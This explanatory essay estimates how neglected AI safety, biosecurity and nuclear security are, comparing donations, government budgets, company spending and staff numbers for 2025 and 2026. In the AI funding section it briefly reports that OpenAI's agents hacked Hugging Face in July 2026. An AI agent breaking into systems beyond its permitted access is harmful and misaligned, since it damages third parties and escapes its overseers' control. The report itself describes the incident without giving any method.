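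One could exclude anything that a company would do for profit anyway. But motive has no bearing on diminishing returns. If a company has already done the easiest research on getting models to follow instructions, a donor who pays for more of it will get less for the money, whatever the company's reasons were. It makes more sense to ask whether the work reduces the risk in question and whether others benefit from it. A filter that stops a chatbot from swearing does nothing to prevent an AI takeover. A published method for detecting deception in models could help every developer, whereas a private safeguard protects only one company's systems. (Motive does matter for predicting what companies will fund next, since they have less reason to pay for safety work that delays a product.)

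Company work should therefore count at a discount, but there is little evidence for how large the discount should be. Counting all of the $600 million would add 30 to 40% to what donors expected to give in 2026, while counting a tenth would add only 3 to 4%.

AI companies also sometimes use the expertise of donor-funded nonprofits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit, to help analyze the breach. Coefficient Giving had granted Redwood $36 million in November 2025.

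### How many people work on it

The September 2025 count found about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff at AI safety organizations, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the figures were 300 and 100, so the total grew by about 40% a year. A curve fitted to the 2025 data shows technical staff growing by only 21% a year, but it appears to use each organization's 2025 staff count for every year since it was founded, which would leave out the growth of older organizations.

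These numbers are guesses, made largely from organizations' websites, and they leave out people who do safety work elsewhere. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the count, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. Other errors make the count too high. It lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but one of the centre's researchers thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

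The field has almost certainly grown since. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. BlueDot grew from 6 people to 20 in six months, and Kairos doubled over a similar period. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people may complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Not all of them will stay in the field, though MATS, a large fellowship programme, reports that over 80% of its alumni work in it full-time.

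If growth continued at 40%, about 1,500 people were working on AI safety by late 2026. Funding has grown faster. Donors gave about $510,000 for each person in the field in 2025, and the cautious total for 2026 is nearly $1 million per person. Part of the increase comes from multi-year grants, and part comes from Coefficient Giving encouraging its grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries. The thirteen funders in the bulletin have the equivalent of only about 140 full-time staff for AI safety, and Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main limit on its impact.

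### Compared with investment in AI

Funding for AI safety in 2026 adds up to roughly $1.6 billion to $2.6 billion. Donors have committed $1.5 billion to $1.85 billion, about $100 million comes from governments, and between $66 million and $600 million from companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, according to a tally made after their first-quarter results and reported by Tom's Hardware. That is about $280 to $450 for every dollar going to AI safety.

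The companies invested about $410 billion in 2025, about 720 times what the bulletin's funders gave. In 2026 the ratio fell to about 390, using the bulletin's full total.

The comparison shows how easily the industry could change the size of the safety field. One per cent of the planned investment would be over $7 billion, several times the total counted above. The comparison is less useful for measuring how far safety lags behind the development of more capable AI. Most of the $725 billion is for data centers, chips and other equipment, some of which will run ordinary cloud services, while much of the safety money pays salaries. The $725 billion also leaves out spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers.

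The ratio also doesn't measure neglectedness as the formula defines it. If the four companies doubled their investment, another $1 million would still raise the AI safety field's resources by the same percentage. The extra investment could change other parts of the calculation, by making a catastrophe more likely or leaving less time for research to succeed.

Safety funding also depends partly on how well the AI industry does. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Anthropic's stock market listing may bring in many new donors, but their wealth would depend on AI too. Chen asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One thought the chance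 was probably above 10%, and another suggested that safety funding would matter much less if that happened.

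## Money and people working on biological and nuclear risk

Governments spend far more on biological and nuclear threats than anyone spends on AI safety. In 2025 the US health department had $6.7 billion for vaccines, drugs and tests to use in biological attacks, pandemics and similar emergencies, at least five times the worldwide total for AI safety that year. But much of the department's money goes to diseases that could not cause a worst-case pandemic. The nine countries with nuclear weapons spent $119 billion, but this paid for the weapons themselves. Donors who focus on preventing the worst outcomes in either field have far less to give.

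### US spending on biodefense

The $6.7 billion pays for medical countermeasures, which also cover chemical and radiation emergencies. ASPR, which leads the health department's emergency preparations, breaks down the spending in its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had $2.9 billion for research. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to take promising products through trials and into production, had $2.1 billion. The Strategic National Stockpile, a reserve of medical supplies, had $980 million. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shared the remaining $700 million.

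The total depends heavily on which programmes it includes. The armed forces have their own chemical and biological defense programme, for which the administration requested $1.61 billion in 2026. A trade magazine, Leader's Edge (2025), counts more than $20 billion a year and tens of thousands of staff, but it includes agencies such as the National Science Foundation, which funds basic biology. Even the $6.7 billion may be too high. NIH research makes up more than 40% of it, and ASPR warns that the NIH figures overestimate the relevant work, because the NIH's infectious disease institute no longer treats biodefense as a separate programme.

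For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the Trump administration proposed cutting $17.9 billion from the NIH and $3.6 billion from the CDC, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Urges Congress to Reject President's FY 2026 Budget Request*. Congress rejected most of the cuts. The administration had wanted to take $33.3 billion from the health department's discretionary budget, but Congress kept it at $125.8 billion, according to Fierce Biotech's *White House floats 12.5% budget cut for HHS in FY2027*. The law Trump signed on 3 February 2026 raised the NIH's budget by $415 million to $47.2 billion, according to Kuo (2026), in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*.

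Congress also gave the countermeasure programmes more than the administration requested. BARDA's programmes received $2.21 billion, against a request of $1.78 billion, and the stockpile received $1 billion instead of $750 million. The administration then proposed new cuts for 2027. Except for the 2026 total, the figures in the table are from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. ASPR's published table repeats the 2025 total for 2026, so the 2026 total here is based on the cut that the agency describes.

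| ASPR budget line ($ million) | 2025 | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, main budget | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield (BARDA) | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Pandemic influenza (BARDA) | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Health care readiness | 305 | 307 | 30 |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefense | 10 | 10 | 327 |
| Program management | none | none | 290 |
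| Whole agency, including smaller lines | 3,628 | 3,693 | 3,337 |

Some of the changes are smaller or larger than they look. About $105 million of BARDA's $396 million cut is salaries moved to the new line for program management. The line for pandemic preparedness and biodefense would grow more than thirtyfold, but the increase appears to pay mostly for making and storing the ingredients of everyday medicines in the United States. The request would also end a $240 million program that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies. Adding up budget lines by name would therefore show a large increase in pandemic preparedness, even though the agency's total would fall by nearly 10%.

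Money that Congress approves doesn't always reach the work. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled 22 BARDA mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Developers can adapt an mRNA vaccine to a new virus unusually quickly, so these projects were probably more relevant to an unfamiliar pathogen than most of what BARDA buys.

The department has also lost about 18,000 full-time-equivalent employees since January 2025, including 4,300 at the NIH and 3,000 at the CDC, according to *Highlights of the Administration's FY 2027 Budget* (2026) from HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. The CDC's loss is about twice the size of the AI safety workforce, although many of those who left presumably did not work on pandemics.

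In July 2026, ASPR estimated that the countermeasures the US needs would cost $66.9 billion from 2025 to 2029. That is twice what the government would spend if it held funding at the level requested for 2026. BARDA alone would need $13.7 billion in 2027, about eight times what the President's budget requests for its programmes that year.

These figures are weak evidence of neglect, because the agencies that would receive the money estimated the need themselves, without considering what else the government has to pay for. The gap would also be at least $2 billion smaller if BARDA and the stockpile kept the budgets Congress gave them in 2026. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations also criticizes the plan in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, arguing that the agencies' competing interests and lack of coordination keep the government from setting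 clear priorities. If he is right, part of any increase would go to whichever programme had the strongest backing.

### How a large budget can miss the worst case

The stockpile's purchases of anthrax vaccine are the best-known example. Anthrax spores can kill many of the people who breathe them in, but the disease almost never spreads from person to person, so even a terrible attack on a city could not become a pandemic.

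In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. US biodefense funding rose from roughly $700 million that year to about $4 billion in 2002, then peaked at nearly $8 billion in 2005. Much of it went to preparing for more anthrax attacks. The national stockpile bought its anthrax vaccine from a single supplier, Emergent BioSolutions. In an April letter to the company, the House Oversight Committee (2021) wrote that Emergent had raised the vaccine's price by 800% since acquiring it in 1998, and that as a result the vaccine had taken nearly half of the stockpile's budget through most of the previous decade. The letter opened the committee's investigation, so these were initial claims rather than conclusions.

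The purchases may have been reasonable as protection against terrorism, since anthrax is a proven weapon and few private customers would buy the vaccine. But the vaccine took up almost half of the stockpile's budget, so counting the whole budget as work on worst-case pandemics would have overstated that work.

Anthrax vaccine seems to take a much smaller share now. ASPR plans for the stockpile to spend $30 million a year on Cyfendus, a newer anthrax vaccine, which is about 3% of the stockpile's 2025 budget. Other products for threats that don't spread still take a lot of money. Between 2025 and 2029 the stockpile expects to need $2.8 billion to replace products that BARDA first bought for it. Adding up the plan's entries, about 56% of that would go to anthrax, botulism and radiation injuries, 24% to smallpox and 20% to Ebola. (The stockpile buys some other supplies separately, including antiviral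 drugs for influenza.)

The law reinforces this preference for familiar threats. BARDA can spend Project BioShield money, $850 million in 2026, only on threats that the Department of Homeland Security has formally identified. The biological ones include anthrax, botulinum toxin, smallpox, plague, Ebola and Marburg virus. The list does not include engineered pathogens that nobody has seen before, although a drug or vaccine for a listed pathogen might also work against a modified version of it.

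Some of the government's other work would help against almost any pathogen. ASPR assigns about 65% of its five-year estimate to emerging infectious diseases and to tools that work against several threats, such as broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and reusable vaccine methods. NIH researchers study representative members of dangerous virus families to speed up the development of vaccines for related viruses. The two largest items within that 65%, though, are pandemic influenza and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Influenza could cause a pandemic, and equipment bought for it would be useful in a worse one. Resistant bacteria already kill many people but are unlikely to make civilization collapse.

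Ethiopia confirmed its first cases of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, on 14 November 2025 and began a trial of an experimental vaccine 24 days later. The vaccine was ready to test because BARDA had already been paying for its development. The outbreak ended with 14 confirmed cases, too few for the trial to show whether the vaccine worked. A wholly new pathogen would have no candidate vaccine ready to test.

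It is hard to say what fraction of the $6.7 billion reduces the risk of a worst-case pandemic, because agencies do not sort their spending by how many people a threat might kill. A tenth of it would be $670 million, which is more than the main AI safety donors gave in 2025, while 1% would be $67 million.

### International bodies and specialist groups

Pandemic work is also hard to separate from other spending at international health organizations. The World Health Organization's member states approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 combined, most of it for health problems other than pandemics. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which paid for the Marburg vaccine trial, is more specialized and develops vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics.

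Much international health work also depends on American money. KFF's *White House Releases FY26 Budget Request* shows that the administration wanted to cut the State Department's and US Agency for International Development's global health programmes from $10 billion to $3.8 billion in 2026, and to close the CDC's $693 million Global Health Center. These programmes do much more than prepare for pandemics, but cutting them could weaken pandemic detection even if no budget labelled "pandemic" were cut, because HIV or malaria clinics and laboratories may be the first to detect a new disease.

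The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned such weapons since 1975, is by far the smallest of these international efforts. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that it had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. The organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons employs about 500 people, mainly because the chemical treaty provides for inspections and the biological one does not. A donor could not close the gap simply by hiring more people, since governments would first have to agree on what they could inspect.

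A few private funders and nonprofits concentrate on pandemics that could be much worse than Covid-19. Coefficient Giving, the largest of the funders, has typically given tens of millions of dollars a year in biosecurity grants. In September 2026 it announced that it was expanding its work on both biosecurity and AI. Sentinel Bio is a smaller philanthropic fund with a similar focus. Blueprint Biosecurity works on protection that doesn't require knowing the pathogen in advance, such as better masks and ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air. SecureBio looks for new pathogens in wastewater and tests whether AI models give dangerous help with biology. These nonprofits have dozens of employees, compared with thousands at the government agencies.

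Their defenses are meant to work against a pathogen that isn't on any official list, so a dollar given to them is much more likely to count as relevant spending than an average dollar spent on the stockpile. That doesn't mean the dollar does more good, since an untested defense may fail.

Private investors have also put money into biosecurity. Valthos, which makes software for detecting biological threats, has raised $30 million. Red Queen Bio, which designs treatments for possible biological weapons, has raised $15 million, and Aclid, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, has raised $4 million. Valthos and Red Queen Bio will probably need governments as customers, so the federal budget affects them as well.

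### Donors to nuclear security

Private donors have never given much to nuclear security, and they now give less than they did in the late 2010s. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put their giving at about $47 million a year, using data that mostly covers 2014 to 2020. Toma ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, the donor network that collects the data, and wrote the report with a grant from a fund at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. About $15 million of the $47 million came from the MacArthur Foundation. In *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation reports a similar amount, $100 million from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year.

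The yearly totals vary a lot. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting website, lists these figures from the Peace and Security Funding Map, the public version of the funders' data:

| Year | Private funding for nuclear issues ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | 49.8 |
| 2020 | 33.5 |
| 2021 | 27.2 |

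A forecasting question is a second-hand source, and its figures are hard to reconcile with Toma's. The five years from 2016 to 2020 average $57 million, so an average of $47 million from 2014 to 2020 would require only about $22 million a year in 2014 and 2015. That is possible, but the two totals may also count different grants. The 2018 peak could reflect a few large grants that covered several years, and the low 2021 figure could partly reflect foundations that had yet to report. However, late reporting probably does not fully explain a fall of two-thirds in three years.

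The money also came from very few donors. *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger*, an opinion article published in the Chronicle of Philanthropy before MacArthur left the field, attributed nearly 60% of one year's nuclear funding to MacArthur, while Toma's averages imply a third. By either measure, a decision by MacArthur's board could change the whole field's budget.

MacArthur left after a final $30 million programme that ran from 2021 to 2023. It had concluded that it could not reach its goals in time. Ten organizations it regarded as anchors of the field shared $12.8 million of the $30 million, according to the foundation's evaluation. Toma expected the remaining gap to be only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy planned to start giving around $10 million. Founders Pledge had estimated a gap of more than $7 million. Toma was more worried about lost expertise, because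 many of the groups MacArthur supported had few other large donors.

The decline began long before MacArthur's exit. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, cite a count of American foundations that made grants in international security, a broader field, which fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Several prominent funders, including the Ford Foundation, withdrew in the 2000s. Persbo and Seyle have an interest in attracting other donors because they work at PAX sapiens, a peacebuilding organization that makes grants in this field. However, the count comes from a MacArthur official writing in 2001.

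Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, says it is the largest remaining private funder of work on nuclear risk. Its nuclear programme has given just over $160 million in four decades, not adjusted for inflation. Coefficient Giving committed about the same amount in a single grant to Resolution, the new AI alignment organization.

In April 2025 Carnegie and several other donors formed the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with $10.2 million to distribute over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Its members include Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens. The first open call drew nearly 500 applications. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the 12 that received grants, which total $5.44 million. The Massachusetts Institute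 of Technology received $600,000 to study how inspectors could verify compliance with the ban on nuclear weapons in space, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison received $491,000 to model the effects of a nuclear war. The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, a London research group, received $473,500 to estimate the size of China's nuclear programme from public information.

Only about one in forty applications succeeded. Funding every applicant at the average award of about $453,000 would have cost more than $220 million. This suggests that many people in the field could start projects if they had money. It is weaker evidence of how many of those projects deserved funding, since an open call for half a million dollars also attracts weak proposals. Nine of the twelve grants were below $500,000, although Axios had reported that awards would probably start at that amount.

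Donors gave $33.5 million to nuclear security in 2020, close to the middle of Ord's range for spending on AI risk that year. AI safety donors now give far more. The cautious estimate of their giving in 2026 is $1.5 billion, over 30 times Toma's average for nuclear security and 55 times the 2021 figure. Half of that, to allow for multi-year grants, would still be more than 15 times the nuclear average.

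### Governments and the weapons themselves

Governments pay for most of the work to keep nuclear material from people who would misuse it. The United States spends roughly $2.5 billion a year on nonproliferation through the agency that also maintains its warheads. That work includes securing or removing material that could be used in a bomb and helping other countries detect smuggling. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of somewhat over €400 million a year. Over a third of that budget pays for inspections and related checks, and much of the rest supports nuclear safety and peaceful uses such as cancer treatment.

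Nonproliferation work mainly aims to keep more countries, or a terrorist group, from getting nuclear weapons. But a large-scale nuclear war would almost certainly involve countries that already have them. Preventing such a war is the job of diplomats and military planners, whose salaries are seldom counted as nuclear security spending. The government figures therefore include a good deal of work on smaller nuclear disasters but omit some of the work on the largest.

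Countries spend far more on nuclear weapons than all of this. *Premeditated* (2026), a report by ICAN, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed countries spent $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, 19% more than the year before. The United States spent $69.2 billion, more than the other eight combined. The next largest spenders were China ($13.5 billion), the United Kingdom ($12.6 billion) and Russia ($9.5 billion).

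The American figure is the most important and is plausible. Toma, using an earlier projection by the Congressional Budget Office, gave $63.4 billion a year, and the office's projection for 2025 to 2034 is $946 billion, or about $95 billion a year. The Chinese figure is much less certain. China publishes no reliable number, so ICAN assumes that China spends 4% of its military budget on nuclear weapons, partly based on a 2011 estimate. China's arsenal has grown a great deal since then, and the true share could easily be higher.

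At $119 billion a year, the nuclear-armed countries spend as much as the Consortium's first round in about 24 minutes, and as much as the 2021 total for private nuclear security funding in two hours. The companies ICAN studied paid lobbyists in France and the United States more than $138 million in 2025, about five times that 2021 total, although the lobbying covered all of their business, not just nuclear weapons.

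Some spending on the arsenals makes them safer, since the same budgets cover new missiles, locks that prevent an unauthorized launch, and warning systems that produce fewer false alarms. Supporters of deterrence would argue that the weapons themselves prevent wars between great powers, while ICAN regards the same spending as preparation for mass murder. If even 1% of the $119 billion went to making an accidental or unauthorized launch less likely, that would be $1.2 billion a year, about 25 times what Toma found private donors giving to the whole field.

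## Why the neglectedness ranking depends on what is counted

Nuclear risk is the most neglected of the three if only donations are counted, and AI risk is the least. If government spending is counted too, AI risk is the most neglected. The table compares four definitions of the relevant resources. Most figures are for 2025, but those for nuclear donations cover 2014 to 2021.

| Resources included | AI | Biology | Nuclear | Order, most neglected first |
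|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | $566 million | $65 million or more | $27–47 million | Nuclear, biology, AI |
| Donations and government spending | $670 million (partly a guess) | $6.8 billion (US only) | $2.7 billion (partly a guess) | AI, nuclear, biology |
| Only work aimed at the worst case | $570–670 million (guess) | $130–740 million (guess) | $30 million–$1.2 billion (guess) | Unclear |
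| People, including government staff | 1,100 (guess) | Thousands (guess) | Thousands (guess) | AI, then unclear |

The biology figure in the first row includes only what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Nuclear and biology could easily switch places in the ranking, because 80,000 Hours' profile of nuclear war put nuclear donations in 2021 at $57–190 million, two to seven times the funding map's figure for that year.

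The second row adds about $100 million of government spending on AI safety, a guess based on staff numbers. For biology, it adds the US health department's $6.7 billion for medical countermeasures. For nuclear risk, it adds US spending on nonproliferation and the roughly one-third of the International Atomic Energy Agency's budget that pays for inspections, but not spending on the weapons themselves.

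In the estimates of spending on work aimed at the worst case, the biology range includes between 1% and 10% of the health department's money. The nuclear range runs from donations alone to donations plus 1% of what the nuclear-armed countries spend on their arsenals. At the low ends of the ranges, nuclear risk is the most neglected and AI the least. At the high ends, the order is reversed. Nobody knows enough about how governments divide their budgets to say which order is closer to the truth.

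The ranking by number of people also depends on whether government staff are counted. About 850 of the 1,100 people in AI safety work outside governments and the large AI companies. If each worker costs $200,000 a year, the donations in the first row would pay for about 300 people in biosecurity and 140 to 240 in nuclear security. AI therefore again looks the least neglected when government staff are left out.

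AI donors gave 12 to 21 times as much as nuclear donors, but with governments included, nuclear work gets four times as much as AI. If returns are logarithmic, including government money makes a dollar for AI look roughly 50 to 80 times better relative to a dollar for nuclear security. The tournament's superforecasters thought AI only five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Someone who accepts their estimates, and thinks the two fields equally tractable, would put nuclear security first when counting only donors and AI first when counting governments too. On Ord's estimates, which put the risk from AI 100 times higher than the risk from nuclear weapons, AI comes first either way.

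The second row is also changing fast. With the donations expected for 2026, nuclear work gets only about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much money as work on AI risk. Including company safety teams at the highest estimate, $600 million, would almost close the gap.

### Mistakes in counting

People can easily pair the importance of a broad problem with the spending on a narrow part of it. For example, someone might estimate how much better the world would be if governments and companies made wiser decisions, then count only the few people who describe their job as improving institutional decision-making. This leaves out everyone else who already tries to make those institutions work better, so it exaggerates how many easy gains remain. Similarly, pairing the whole danger of nuclear war with the $47 million that donors give makes the field look 57 times as neglected as pairing it with the $2.7 billion.

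The opposite mistake is to compare the $6.8 billion for biology with the risk of a worst-case pandemic. That figure includes purchases such as anthrax vaccine, so the comparison makes biology look too well funded.

The figures for benefit and spending should cover the same work. A donor interested in emergency food, for example, would count only the benefit of limiting the harm from a nuclear winter, and only the money going to that work.

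People also compare fields using a single year or country, because nobody can add up all the spending. That is fairly safe for similar problems whose funding rises and falls together, but funding for AI and nuclear security is moving in opposite directions, so the choice of years changes the comparison. AI donors gave about 7 times as much in 2025 as nuclear donors gave in 2018, their best recent year. The highest forecast for AI in 2026 is 68 times what nuclear donors gave in 2021. The biology figure covers only the United States, which may spend an unusually large or small share of the world total.

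A single organization can be even less representative. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a post about one of Longview Philanthropy's funds, Longview had six AI grantmakers and four nuclear ones going into 2026. Counting only those grantmakers would make the two fields look almost equally well served.

Unfamiliar spending is easy to miss. People in effective altruism tend to know the AI safety nonprofits and few of the officials who work on arms control. They may also look only for spending labeled with the field's name, which leaves out diplomats who reduce nuclear risk by calming a crisis between two nuclear powers. One estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum put AI safety spending at about $80 million a year, until a reader asked about the work inside companies. Including that work raised the total by 43%, to $114 million. The error was small compared with the differences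 in the table, but the author had believed the original figure already included companies.

Diminishing returns depend on all past work, not just on this year's budget. Researchers have studied nuclear war for about eighty years, and a proposal that looks neglected may be one they tested and abandoned decades ago. Annual figures therefore make an old field look more neglected than it is, relative to a young one.

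For donations, though, AI safety's rapid growth has made up much of this difference. Forty years of nuclear donations at an average of $47 million a year would come to $1.9 billion, a little less than what AI safety donors are expected to give in 2025 and 2026 combined. Old spending also loses value as experts retire, treaties lapse and weapons change, so a dollar from 1985 should count for less than one from last year, though nobody has worked out how much less.

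Counting past spending can also make a field look less neglected than it is, because a new method may open up easy gains in an old field. When fracking made new gas deposits accessible, what companies had already spent on conventional drilling was a poor guide to how much easily extracted gas those deposits held.

### The dispute over nuclear donations

People often cite MacArthur's departure from nuclear security as a reason to give to the field. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion objected that even losing every donor would reduce the field's total spending by only 1.16%. If returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar would rise by about 1%.

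That percentage compares the $47 million in donations with an estimated $4.04 billion in total spending. The estimate is based on a guess by 80,000 Hours that the field receives between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. The participant treated those figures as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the amount by ten. The median is about $3.2 billion, but the long upper tail raises the mean to $4.04 billion.

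A critic replied that the range was "entirely made up" and that a similar guess for AI, if it counted officials who work on technology regulation, might also reach billions. The criticism of the range is fair but barely affects the argument, because donors' share would be about 5% if the true total were $1 billion and 0.5% if it were $10 billion. American nonproliferation spending alone keeps the share below 2%.

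The stronger reply was that private and government money fund different work. Governments spend a lot on nuclear issues, but they seldom pay outsiders to challenge their policies, advise their opponents in the legislature or lobby them to change course. If hardly anyone else funds such work, a donor may find good opportunities even when the government's budget is large. A large budget can even make private money more valuable, because there is more government spending to redirect.

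Suppose, for example, that a $500,000 project might persuade a government to move $27 million, or 1% of the $2.7 billion, into work that reduces risk twice as much per dollar as the work it funds now. Success would do as much good as an extra $27 million of ordinary spending. The project would therefore do more expected good per dollar than ordinary spending if its chance of success were better than 1 in 54.

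The first participant accepted that the two kinds of money are not fully interchangeable, but doubted that this made donations especially valuable. Any field has some neglected projects, and there may be good reasons why nobody has funded them. The participant also argued that governments would pay for such projects if they were clearly better than existing work, but this argument is weak for projects that criticize governments. The participant argued more persuasively that someone who counts only private spending must also count only the part of the risk that private money can reduce. For instance, independent research might change a country's policy on launching weapons, but it cannot directly replace an unreliable warning satellite.

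Several kinds of evidence could settle the disagreement. MacArthur's exit is a natural experiment. Private money was easy to replace if governments or other donors took over the projects that lost their grants, but not if the work ended and officials lost advice they had been using. Specialists could also score all the applications to the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, including the rejected ones, without knowing which had won. More money would buy good work if the twentieth or fiftieth proposal was nearly as good as the twelfth, but a steep drop in quality would mean the shortage is of good projects. The most important evidence would be a record of what earlier grants changed, including those that changed nothing, since a list of successes cannot show whether the odds are better than 1 in 54.

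The argument for counting independent money separately in nuclear security also applies to biosecurity and AI. In biosecurity, donors' spending is also tiny compared with the government's. In AI, companies have the large budgets, and Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger told Smith that creating guardrails is a natural role for philanthropy because governments won't move as fast and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. If independent money is counted separately in all three fields, the donations row matters most, and AI is the least neglected.

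### Money that has yet to arrive

Today's spending is also a poor measure of neglect if a field will receive much more money before the danger arrives. This seems most likely in AI safety, because the staff and founders of AI companies have become very rich and many have promised to give away much of their wealth.

Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the charitable plans that depend on the company's stock. Anthropic has put 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund, which was worth about $74 billion five days after the offering. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion more, and Anthropic matches each pledged share with up to three others. Together, the fund, pledges and matches were worth about $144 billion, or 78 times what AI safety donors expected to give in 2026.

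Anthropic's seven founders have also said they will give away 80% of their stock. According to Sataua (2026), *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion in October. It was worth $112 billion at the November share price. The pledge is not legally binding, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money or when.

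The OpenAI Foundation is the other large source. By late September it had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programs and had paid out nearly $200 million, according to a press report that Manifund cites. It lists AI resilience as one of three initial priorities, alongside curing diseases.

In the best-known forecast of what this will mean for charities, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion, according to the technology news site TNW. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be about $37 billion. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), a series from the Center for Global Development, forecasts that AI wealth will produce more, $50 billion to $100 billion a year.

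The 10% is an assumption, and donors may give much more slowly. At 1%, the same assets would yield $3.7 billion. The historian Benjamin Soskis, quoted in KSL's Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, thinks few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* also calls the industry's record with windfalls mixed.

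Much of the money will probably go to other causes. The Center for Global Development recommends malaria nets and treatment for severe malnutrition, and animal welfare groups expect a share too. Canelakes lists four commitments, totaling $440 million, that Anthropic has already made to Bay Area nonprofits, research on AI and jobs, a fellowship for young workers, and a group that advocates AI safeguards. The advocacy group's share is $40 million, or 9%.

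The effect on AI safety therefore ranges from slight to very large. If donors paid out 1% of the $370 billion each year and gave 5% of that to AI safety, the field would gain $185 million a year, a tenth of what donors expected to give it in 2026. If they paid out 10% and gave AI safety the same share, it would gain $1.85 billion a year, which would double donations and so roughly halve the value of the next dollar. If they gave AI safety 20% of that larger payout, donations would be five times as high as now.

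Funding that is announced or expected does not always arrive. Manifund reports that the Navigation Fund, a foundation that once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, appears never to have given it. Manifund also expected $350 million from Longview in 2026 in an earlier edition of its bulletin, but the figure in the November edition is $200 million. The most painful case was the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a leading donor to effective altruist causes. People who had left jobs to start AI safety projects with FTX money then had to compete for the funding that remained.

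Even if the new money arrives, how much it matters depends on when. Suppose AI safety gets $2 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, then $8 billion a year from 2028 to 2030. That adds up to $28 billion over five years, compared with $10 billion if spending stayed flat. An estimate based on current spending would overstate neglect nearly threefold for someone who expects the decisive danger at the end of 2030, but not for someone who expects it at the end of 2027, before the extra money arrives. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until late 2027 for some of theirs. Donors can also leave money for years in donor-advised funds, accounts with no minimum annual payout.

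Early funding may also make later funding more useful. Coefficient Giving argues that a dollar now is worth more than one in two years, because organizations need time to hire and plan before they can spend a large increase in funding well. A grant that trains a research manager in 2026 may let a group use ten times its present budget in 2028. This is a stronger argument for funding training, management and new organizations than for funding experiments that a richer field could run later.

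New donors may also leave part of AI safety neglected. Some people in the field expect money from AI company staff to favor technical research over campaigns to restrict the industry. Coefficient Giving has tried to limit this kind of conflict of interest. Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it funds.

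More money for AI safety changes its place in the ranking only if funding for the other fields grows more slowly. Nuclear security funding has not grown similarly, but biosecurity funding has kept up so far, at least at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's AI grants are on track to be about six times as large in 2026 as in 2024, and its biosecurity grants had already grown fivefold by September, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million.

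## Whether more effort would reduce AI risk

Doubling the resources for AI safety would reduce the risk only if the field lacks money and people more than it lacks workable ideas. That seems true of some research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report linked to Anthropic, that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. Others doubt that anyone knows how to attack the most important problem. If they are right, hiring more researchers might achieve little. Governments and companies took several policy steps in 2026, but it is hard to tell how many could have resulted from extra advocacy.

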